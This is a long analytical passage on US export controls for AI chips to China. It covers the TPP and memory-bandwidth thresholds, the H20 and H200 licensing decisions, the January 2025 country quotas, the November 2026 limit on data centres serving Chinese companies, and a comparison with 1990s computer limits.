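| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 14.6 | 0.07 | 69 |

The H20 comes out 19% faster than the H100. The research firm SemiAnalysis had put the difference at a little over 20% in November 2023, when the H20's specifications leaked. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but newer memory, so it has the same TPP and is 43% faster at this task. (The H100's score is 15,832 at 8 bits and 15,824 at 16 bits because of rounding in the advertised speeds.)

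A company with many customers handles their requests in groups, so that the chip reads the parameters once for everyone in the group. The reading time stays the same, but the arithmetic grows with the number of users. The arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. With 200 users, the H100 would produce about 4.5 times as many tokens per second as the H20.

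That comparison overstates the H100's advantage because it leaves out the intermediate results the chip stores for each conversation. The chip has to reread these results for every new token and can't share them between users. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 1.3 gigabytes at 8 bits. On an eight-chip server filled with such conversations, the H20's output comes within about a fifth of the H100's, despite its much lower processing power.

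Other work depends mainly on processing power. When a user submits a long document, the chip can process all the document's tokens together, so it reads the parameters once for thousands of tokens. A 10,000-token document takes at least 0.7 seconds on an H100 and 4.7 seconds on an H20. Most training also depends mainly on processing power, which is why the H20 made Tencent's training run so much more expensive.

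By early 2025, however, the line between training and use had become less clear. Developers of reasoning models have the model generate very large numbers of attempted solutions and then train it on the results. The H20 is well suited to generating those attempts, so a limit based only on processing power understated the chip's usefulness for developing models as well as for running them.

### The December 2024 limit on memory

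The fastest AI chips get their bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies beside the processor in the same package. On 2 December 2024 BIS added this memory to the control list as 3A090.c. The entry covers memory with a bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by the area of the stack or its package) above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

A stack of HBM3, the type used in the H100, delivers about 820 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or about 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A chip of GDDR7, the memory used on gaming cards, delivers about 128 gigabytes per second from a package of 168 square millimetres, or less than 0.8 per square millimetre. BIS had found the kind of gap that officials in the 1990s had looked for between supercomputers and office machines. It could set a limit of 2 without affecting ordinary memory, and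 it observed that every HBM stack then in production exceeded that limit.

But the entry excludes memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing, presumably because such a package is an AI chip and BIS already had limits for those. Those limits did not cover memory, so an exporter needed a licence to send a Chinese company one stack of HBM but not to send it an H20 with 96 gigabytes of the same memory. The million or so H20s that SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver in 2024 would carry as much memory as 750,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

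The exclusion also allowed a cruder form of evasion. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that HBM was reaching China in packages with a cheap logic chip and deliberately weak solder, so that the buyer could detach the memory and use it elsewhere.

### The licence requirement for the H20

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and five days later told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that it applied to AMD's MI308 as well.

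Nvidia's filing mentioned neither TPP nor performance density, and the H20 was still below all the limits in 3A090. The government was using bandwidth to control a chip that the published formula allowed. The filing gave no bandwidth figures, but news reports later put the memory bandwidth limit at 1,400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's next data-centre product for China, the RTX 6000D, used ordinary graphics memory and had a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second.

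The official reason for restricting H20 sales was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A research group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* argued that this had already happened. It said Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, probably in breach of the 2022 supercomputer rule, and that the system DeepSeek used to train V3 probably breached the rule too.

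The claim about Tencent is plausible, since about 4,500 H20s are enough to reach that rule's 32-bit limit of 200 petaflops. The claim about DeepSeek is weaker. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for V3, well short of the roughly 3,000 needed to reach the limit, so the claim holds only if the full system was considerably larger than the part used for V3.

The requirement was expensive for Nvidia because it had designed the H20 mainly for China and had few other buyers for it. The company first expected to write off $5.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, but Nvidia (2025) put the final charge at $4.5 billion. The company also could not ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

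In July 2025 the government reversed course and told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. Critics argued that the payment was illegal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law of 2018 forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. They also argued that the payment did nothing to reduce any threat to American security that H20s in a Chinese supercomputer had posed in April.

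The arrangement had little practical effect. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia says in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, that it earned about $60 million under the August licences. The government's share would have been about $9 million.

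### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security turned this into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Applications to export a chip to China or Macau now get case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applications for chips at or above either limit still face a presumption of denial.

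The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the limits fit them closely. The MI325X performs 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

1,307 × 16 = 20,912

That is 0.4% below the limit.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
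| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | about 56,000 | 8,000 | No |

Some summaries of the rule place the H100 above the limits, but it is below both.

A half-size B300, which Nvidia was reportedly considering for China in 2025, would have a memory bandwidth of only 4,000 gigabytes per second. It would still not qualify, because its fast 4-bit arithmetic would give it a TPP of about 28,000. The limits therefore allow the best chips of one generation but exclude even a half-size chip from the next.

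A chip below the limits qualifies for case-by-case review only if the exporter also makes a series of certifications. One is that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale there. If American customers have received a million H200s, for example, China and Macau together can receive up to 500,000.

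A useful side effect of the cap is that a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero. An exporter can no longer qualify by designing a product for China just under the limits, like Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20, unless Americans buy it too. But the cap counts sales over a product's whole life, so a chip that was once popular in the United States keeps a large allowance for China after American customers have switched to better ones.

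Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a newer generation meant for American users. This requirement responds to a real shortage, but the certification would be hard to check because an official would have to work out what the factories would have made without the Chinese order.

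Other conditions concern the buyer. The chips may not go to military users, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. If the buyer runs a cloud service, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not share the weights (parameters) of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which regularly publishes its models for anyone to download, from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s.

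An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The rule sets no limit on the last two.

The testing requirement also raises revenue. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must bring the chips into the United States for testing before sending them to China, and they incur a 25% tariff when they enter. Because the tariff is a tax on imports, it avoids the constitutional objection to the 15% arrangement.

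The tariff order of 14 January 2026 defines its targets even more narrowly than the BIS rule does, with numerical ranges that effectively describe particular products. It covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, which fits the H200. It also covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s, which fits the MI325X.

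### The argument over selling

BIS justified the rule as a way to preserve American leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. In April 2026 he called doing so "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

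The argument for selling older Nvidia chips to China is that Chinese developers who can't buy them will write their software for Huawei's chips instead, and their purchases will fund Huawei's next designs. If they can buy an older Nvidia chip, the argument goes, they will stay with Nvidia's software while American companies use newer hardware. Computer makers and the Defense Department used a version of this argument in 1999.

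Opponents wanted to keep computing power from Chinese AI companies to preserve the American lead. They can also dispute the commercial argument. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei can make only a few percent as many chips as Nvidia. If that is right, Huawei can probably sell all its chips whether or not Nvidia competes, and an H200 sold to Alibaba adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales.

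Prices support this view. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers were evidently short of chips. The software argument is harder to dismiss because developers' habits can outlast a shortage, but Nvidia can sell China weaker chips that run the same software.

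Nine months before the H200 decision, the government had imposed a licence requirement on the H20, which it treated as a supercomputer risk. The H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the H20 and 6.7 times its processing power, so it is difficult to find a technical reason for treating the H200 as an acceptable sale but not the H20. The main change between the two decisions was in trade policy towards China. The two measures are compatible in law, because both chips need a licence and the January limits only determine how BIS reviews the application.

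Case-by-case review gives reviewers a great deal of discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reports that Kessler pressured staff to speed up the approvals.

### What the United States approved

Licensing records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his legal powers to publish them. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries in some sales.

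EconoTimes lists the approvals for several large buyers, including their subsidiaries:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |

The computing power of the approved chips depends on how it is measured. If all 879,868 were H200s, they would have the TPP of about 5.9 million H20s but the memory bandwidth of only about 1.1 million. Accounting for the AMD chips among them would raise both figures somewhat.

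The committee objected that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The rule bars sales to military users as the export regulations define them, and the Pentagon's list is separate from that definition. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that the Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. If the Pentagon is right about these companies, the ban on military users did little to restrict sales.

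### What China let in

The records, dated 11 May 2026, mark the transactions as approved but not shipped. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. In its annual report, Nvidia said it had received a licence in February for small amounts of H200s, had earned nothing from it, and did not know whether China would allow any imports. In May, Nvidia assumed in its forecast for the next quarter that it would sell no data-centre processors to China. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July.

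AsiaOne cites a July report that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for running models. China would thus import American chips for training, where processing power matters most, and reserve for its own manufacturers much of the work that depends on memory bandwidth.

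The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Placing them in third countries was difficult, because the January rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres there. The buyers could use Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China but Chinese import rules do not treat as part of the mainland.

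By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited by AsiaOne, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Less than two weeks later, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October. She added that it was no longer shipping them (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

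The storage and sales figures do not fit together well. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion, each would have cost $4,000, but 2025 server prices suggest a price above $30,000. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys about 80,000 chips. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong came from sales that Nvidia did not count in the $2.4 billion, or the stockpile estimate is much too high. A total of 80,000 is more consistent with deliveries of about 10,000 chips to each of several companies.

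AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. That is nearly 15 times what Nvidia earned from its licensed chips in the quarter. The orders may not all be delivered, however, and Beijing had already told companies in September 2025 to stop buying the RTX 6000D.

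## Limits on combined computing power: country quotas and data centres

The AI chip limits of 2022 and 2023 applied to individual chips. A buyer in most countries could own as many chips as it could afford, even chips well above the limits. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first limits on combined computing power, in the form of quotas for whole countries. In November 2026 it set another limit on combined computing power, for data centres that rent it to Chinese companies.

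Both sets of limits add up the total processing performance (TPP) of individual chips. A thousand H100s, at 15,832 each, have a combined TPP of 15,832,000. Unlike the old MTOPS formula, this sum doesn't discount additional processors, so it overstates what a big cluster can do with a single program. But it is easy to calculate, and it includes chips joined by an ordinary network, which the computer limits had left out even after clusters exceeded those limits in 2000.

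### The allocations of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out a week before President Biden left office. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could import advanced chips almost freely. China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained barred from importing them. Every other country, from Switzerland and Poland to India and Yemen, received an allocation.

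According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the aim was to reduce the number of spare chips that might reach China, since the government could not police every data centre.

A country in the middle group could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. This limit covered all three years together, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 to import more. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments could double their limit by aligning their export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

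Many purchases did not count towards the national total:

- A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, by notifying BIS instead of applying for a licence.
- A company that passed a security review could get its own allocation for each country where it built data centres. By 2027 this would reach 5.064 billion TPP, or about 320,000 H100s, more than six times the national figure.
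- Approved companies based in the United States or an allied country had no fixed number. They could put no more than 7% of their computing power in any one country of the middle group, and had to keep at least 75% in the United States and allied countries.
- Chips too weak for the control list, such as Nvidia's H20, were exempt, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out.

The national allocation would therefore have mattered most to middling buyers, which wanted more than 1,700 H100s a year but had no special approval.

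### Where the figures came from

BIS evidently started from round numbers of H100s and converted them into TPP. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from an Indian defence research institute, lists the allocations for approved companies as they rose over the three years. All nine are exact multiples of 15,825, which is the H100's 16-bit score rounded up by one:

40,000 × 15,825 = 633,000,000 (first quarter of 2025)

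100,000 × 15,825 = 1,582,500,000 (end of 2025)

320,000 × 15,825 = 5,064,000,000 (2027)

The other two limits fit the same pattern after rounding. Fifty thousand H100s come to 791 million TPP, and 1,700 come to 26.9 million.

Sources disagree about how many chips the quotas allowed. Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, used the H100's dense speed, which excludes the gain from skipping zeros, and arrived at about 50,000 chips. IDSA objected that exporters must use the highest speed a manufacturer advertises, which would double each chip's TPP and cut the quota to about 25,000. But under the technical notes to the 2023 rule, only dense operations count, and the White House described the quota as 50,000 advanced GPUs.

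Other commentators treated chips of different generations as equal. IDSA cites an article that converted the quota into 50,000 of the older A100s, when the correct number is about 158,000. CSIS said the quota was more than double the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, apparently by comparing the quota's 50,000 H100s with GPT-4's 25,000 chips. Those 25,000 chips were A100s, so the quota was more than six times their combined TPP.

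BIS's reason for choosing 50,000 is less clear. The White House said the number left enough for foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. CSIS describes a more ambitious aim of keeping these countries at least a generation behind frontier models, which take 10²⁶ operations to train. The quota alone was too loose to do that. If 50,000 H100s ran at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about two months, although a country would have had to gather its whole allocation in one place.

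The quota would have become tighter as chips improved. CSIS calculated that a quota equal to 50,000 H100s would allow about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, 13,200 of its later GB300s, or 6,400 of the chips it expected in 2027. A country would have got the same TPP in each case, but its share of the world's computing power would have fallen as the allies kept buying. The 7% limit on approved companies would not have tightened, because a share grows with the total. The same is true of the January 2026 cap on H200 sales to China. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that this cap would allow about 890,000 chips.

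The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said a three-year schedule would make the limits predictable for industry. The bureau set no figures for later years because security needs, international politics and the AI industry were changing.

### Why the quotas never took effect

Malaysia had the most to lose, according to CSIS. Developers were planning about 3.5 gigawatts of data centres there by 2027, nearly half of it suited to advanced AI chips. Fifty thousand H100s need roughly 70 megawatts, including power for cooling and the rest of their servers. Oracle, an American cloud company, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and would probably have exceeded the 7% limit.

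CSIS also expected diplomatic damage. Poland and the Baltic states, which strongly support American security policy, were in the same group as Yemen. Countries that were deliberately held back might have reduced their dependence on American technology, though CSIS accepted that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term. CSIS thought that even countries that never reached the limit would resent it, so it was not persuaded by the usual reply that few of them needed so many chips.

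The rule had supporters outside the government. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called it essential for competing with China and stopping chip smuggling, and asked the new administration to strengthen it. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, endorsed the rule's aims but wanted any revision to match the government's capacity to enforce it. CNAS also warned that even a short pause could lead to stockpiling and smuggling.

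By early May 2025 the Trump administration wanted to replace the AI diffusion rule with something simpler, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Exporters were due to start complying on 15 May. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, and attributes the decision to protests from industry and partner governments.

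The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Some of it repeated earlier BIS guidance, so companies could not be sure which parts still reflected the agency's views. BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, including the worldwide licence requirement and a control on the weights of advanced AI models. Since BIS never enforced the quotas, nobody knows whether they would have reduced smuggling or how many countries would have reached them.

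### The data-centre limit of November 2026

The same rule of 19 November addressed a gap in the chip limits, which stopped a Chinese company from buying B300s for its own data centre but not from renting them in someone else's. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

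BIS has not estimated how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that they could have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s by the end of 2026. The estimate ranges from 680,000 to 1.46 million. Even the low figure is far more than the number of H200s that Nvidia appears to have delivered to China, and the central estimate exceeds the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved for sale there.

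Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A company counts as based in a country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the limit as applying to data centres in embargoed countries, but it applies to data centres anywhere abroad that serve companies based in those countries.

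BIS attached the licence requirement to the chip itself rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. American regulations treat a change in how a buyer uses an item, or in who uses it, as a transfer that may need a licence, even if the item stays in the same building. For example, a data centre in Thailand that bought 2,000 H100s to serve local banks would need a licence to rent them later to a developer in Beijing. Installing the chips in a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because BIS excluded such servers from the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content. A data centre in the United States is probably outside the new limit, since its chips were never exported.

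In these regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A chip seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking who the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects sellers and data centres to look for direct and indirect ownership by companies in the restricted countries.

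Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", which would apply to chips they might want to buy later. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rental arrangements contestable, because companies made those arrangements while BIS's published position was that renting was allowed.

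BIS will review applications case by case, whereas a Chinese company that wants to own chips in a third country still faces a presumption of denial. A data centre in Malaysia therefore has a better chance of getting permission to rent B300s to a Chinese developer than the developer has of getting permission to buy them for its own data centre there.

The limit of 12 million TPP applies to one data centre or to a group of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster explains that sites are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator has three sites, each providing 5 million TPP to Chinese customers. Each is below the limit if run separately, but if the operator manages them as one system, they provide 15 million TPP and need a licence.

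### How many chips make 12 million

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a B300 about 56,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758

12,000,000 ÷ 56,000 = 214

More exactly, the limit allows a data centre to provide up to 757 H100s or 214 B300s. The next table converts the 2025 allocations in the same way.

| Limit | Combined TPP | H100s | B200s (36,000 each) | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 | 14,100 |
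| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 319,900 | 140,700 | 90,400 |
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 | 747 | 480 |
| Data centre serving restricted companies | 12 million | 758 | 333 | 214 |

The limit on B300s is so low partly because the chip's score comes from its 4-bit arithmetic, which is 5.6 times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic. If the 4-bit arithmetic were only four times as fast, both formats would give a score of 40,000, and the limit would be 300 chips.

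Combined TPP can't accurately measure usable speed both for customers that train models with 16-bit numbers and for those that run finished models at 4 bits. A customer training at 16 bits gets about 29% less usable speed from 214 B300s than from 758 H100s, though the two groups have the same combined TPP. A customer running finished models at 4 bits can use all the speed that the B300s' TPP represents, which is more than it could get from the H100s, because they have no 4-bit arithmetic.

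The limit is still tight by the standards of large AI companies. A data centre with 758 H100s draws about one megawatt. CSIS cites a forecast that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia alone by 2027. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips. CSIS puts each chip at about 60,000 TPP, so three racks exceed the limit.

At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 757 H100s would take more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. They could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months instead of the original two. The limit therefore still allows a capable model to be trained in one place, but not a frontier model.

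### Objections and replies

Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises them to focus on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. The firm also suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

For some kinds of work, a developer can easily avoid the rule by renting chips from separate operators. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. It would then have about 111 million TPP, more than nine times the limit, although no operator would provide more than 12 million. The developer could not easily train one large model this way, because the chips would have to exchange results over long distances. But the sites would need almost no communication with each other to serve users or to generate the attempted solutions from which reasoning models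 learn. BIS says it wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models, but the limit is much better suited to restricting training.

Measuring rented computing power by its speed also does not account for how long a customer rents the chips. A company that rents 2,000 H100s for a week exceeds 12 million TPP, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under the limit and can do 18 times as much computing. The limit applies only to chips in 3A090 and the servers that contain them, so a data centre can buy 10,000 H20s, with a combined TPP of nearly 24 million, without needing a licence under the new provision.

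Enforcement is harder still, because data centre operators know how many chips a customer rents but often not what the chips are running. The exemption for commercial recommender systems depends on that use, and ByteDance, which has one of the world's largest recommender businesses, also develops advanced AI models. Such a customer could claim that its rented chips serve video recommendations, much as a buyer in the 1990s could claim to be civilian. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. Those penalties give governments a reason to cooperate, but they do not help anyone detect a misdescribed program or an order split among ten suppliers.

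Cloud companies' main burden is finding out who ultimately owns their customers, including those who come through a reseller. They must keep checking after the chips arrive, because a new customer can push a data centre over the limit. The threshold reduces this work somewhat, since a customer renting a few dozen chips is unlikely to matter unless many other customers are also based in restricted countries.

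The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls on Chinese companies that want to own such chips abroad. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) adds that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar said the rule closed loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". BIS's argument for consistency is good, but it would also justify a presumption of denial, which BIS did not adopt.

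China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, the day after BIS released the text, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies face a deadline only four weeks after comments close, so they may have to apply for licences before they know whether BIS will change the limit or the way it counts linked sites.

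## How long each limit lasted, and what made it fail

The data-centre limit of November 2026 is a fixed figure, like nearly every limit since 1991. How long a fixed figure stays useful depends on how far it is above ordinary products and how fast those products improve:

expected life = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ ordinary product)

The logarithm is the number of times an ordinary computer's rating must double to reach the limit. If the limit is eight times that rating, reaching it takes three doublings. At two years per doubling, the limit lasts six years.

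### Two limits worked through

The limit of 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers in China and Russia took effect in August 1999. The table uses ratings that manufacturers gave GAO that October and assumes that performance doubles every two years.

| Machine with Intel chips, October 1999 | Rating (MTOPS) | Doublings to reach 12,300 | Expected life of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-processor server | 8,983 | 0.45 | 11 months |
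| Four-processor server | 4,584 | 1.42 | 34 months |
| Two-processor server | 2,383 | 2.37 | 57 months |
| Single-processor computer | 1,710 | 2.85 | 68 months |

The limit lasted seven months. The administration had based it on eight-processor servers, and chips were then improving faster than the two-year rule predicted. If it had treated two-processor servers as the ordinary product, it could have defended the same limit for nearly five years.

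The dispute over whether computers were "widely available" was therefore largely about which machine to put in the formula. GAO recommended that the Commerce Department define "widely available" and "controllability". Commerce replied that the terms required judgment and offered only to explore whether definitions would be useful.

For the AI chip limit of 4,800 TPP, the formula gives a negative number. When the limit took effect in October 2022, Nvidia's H100 already scored 15,824. Peak 16-bit speed doubles about every 1.43 years, so:

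1.43 × log₂(4,800 ÷ 15,824) = −2.5 years

The limit matched the best chips of spring 2020, when Nvidia announced the A100. In 1999 a negative result would have been a reason to raise the limit, but in 2022 it was the aim of the policy.

The RTX 4090, a consumer gaming card, also exceeded the limit from the day it went on sale. Exporters avoided a full licence application only because of the rule's other provisions.

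### Growth of the limits and of the chips

The civilian limit for China and Russia rose from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 190,000 in March 2002, a factor of 27, or an average doubling every 15 to 16 months. The limit did not change until August 1999, so the entire increase took place in the last 31 months of that period.

Faster chips explain only part of the increase from the 1999 limit of 12,300 MTOPS. An eight-processor server with the Itanium chips of 2002 would have rated about 45,500 MTOPS, or 3.7 times that limit. The remaining factor of about 4.2 came from changing the reference machine from an eight-processor server to a 32-processor one.

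That switch went badly. The President's report of December 2001 named ten companies that would make 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002. GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys was making such a server in May 2002. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, because they saw little software or demand for such a powerful machine. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter.

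Commerce had relied on what the industry told it and had not formally studied foreign availability. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had asked for a higher limit. In August 2000 the administration had chosen a limit that new chips were about to overtake, and sixteen months later it chose one that the market had not reached.

The United States also raised the limit without waiting for the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. State Department officials warned that this could make later agreements harder to reach, but it does not seem to have done so here. Wassenaar's members agreed to changes in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted 190,000 MTOPS as its control-list level in 2003 to carry them out.

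| Figure | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian licence limit for China and Russia, in MTOPS | January 1996 to March 2002 | 27 times | 15 to 16 months |
| Computer limit, in weighted teraflops | April 2006 to August 2014 | 11 times | 29 months |
| Licence limit for AI chips, in TPP | October 2022 to November 2026 | None | None |
| Highest TPP of any Nvidia chip | 2020 to 2025 | 11 times | About 17 months |

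The TPP limit has stayed at 4,800 while the best chip has risen to about 56,000. In January 2026, however, BIS introduced a threshold of 21,000 TPP, below which it reviews applications for China case by case. This single step from 4,800 to 21,000, after 39 months, is equivalent to doubling every 18 months. It is nearly as large as the increase would have been if the limit had risen in line with Nvidia's chips.

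### How the chip growth rates were measured

The 1.43-year doubling time comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to each specification:

Y = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year and β is the growth rate. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, which was fitted by ordinary regression, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. Peak 16-bit speed grew by 62% a year and 32-bit speed by 51%, doubling every 1.43 and 1.67 years respectively. The 16-bit speed of each year's fastest chip doubled every 1.32 years. Memory bandwidth doubled about every 3.4 years.

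These figures depend partly on which speeds the researchers used. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years, then switched to Tensor Core speeds as soon as a chip had Tensor Cores. Adding 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold, and Nvidia may not find another gain of that size.

The research group Epoch AI had earlier measured growth of only 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.25 years. Its study covered 170 devices from several makers and tracked Tensor Cores separately from ordinary arithmetic units. The faster estimate is probably better for predicting TPP, because the rule uses a chip's highest score, whichever circuits produce it.

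Del Sozzo and colleagues also calculated the gap between the best chip on the American market and the best one that Nvidia could export to restricted countries. Under the 2023 limits, the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. After the decision to allow H200 sales, the gap in TPP fell to 3.54 times, and the gap in TPP per dollar fell from 5.16 times to 2.57. The TPP gap would have been the same under the 2022 rule, because the H800 had the same TPP as the H200.

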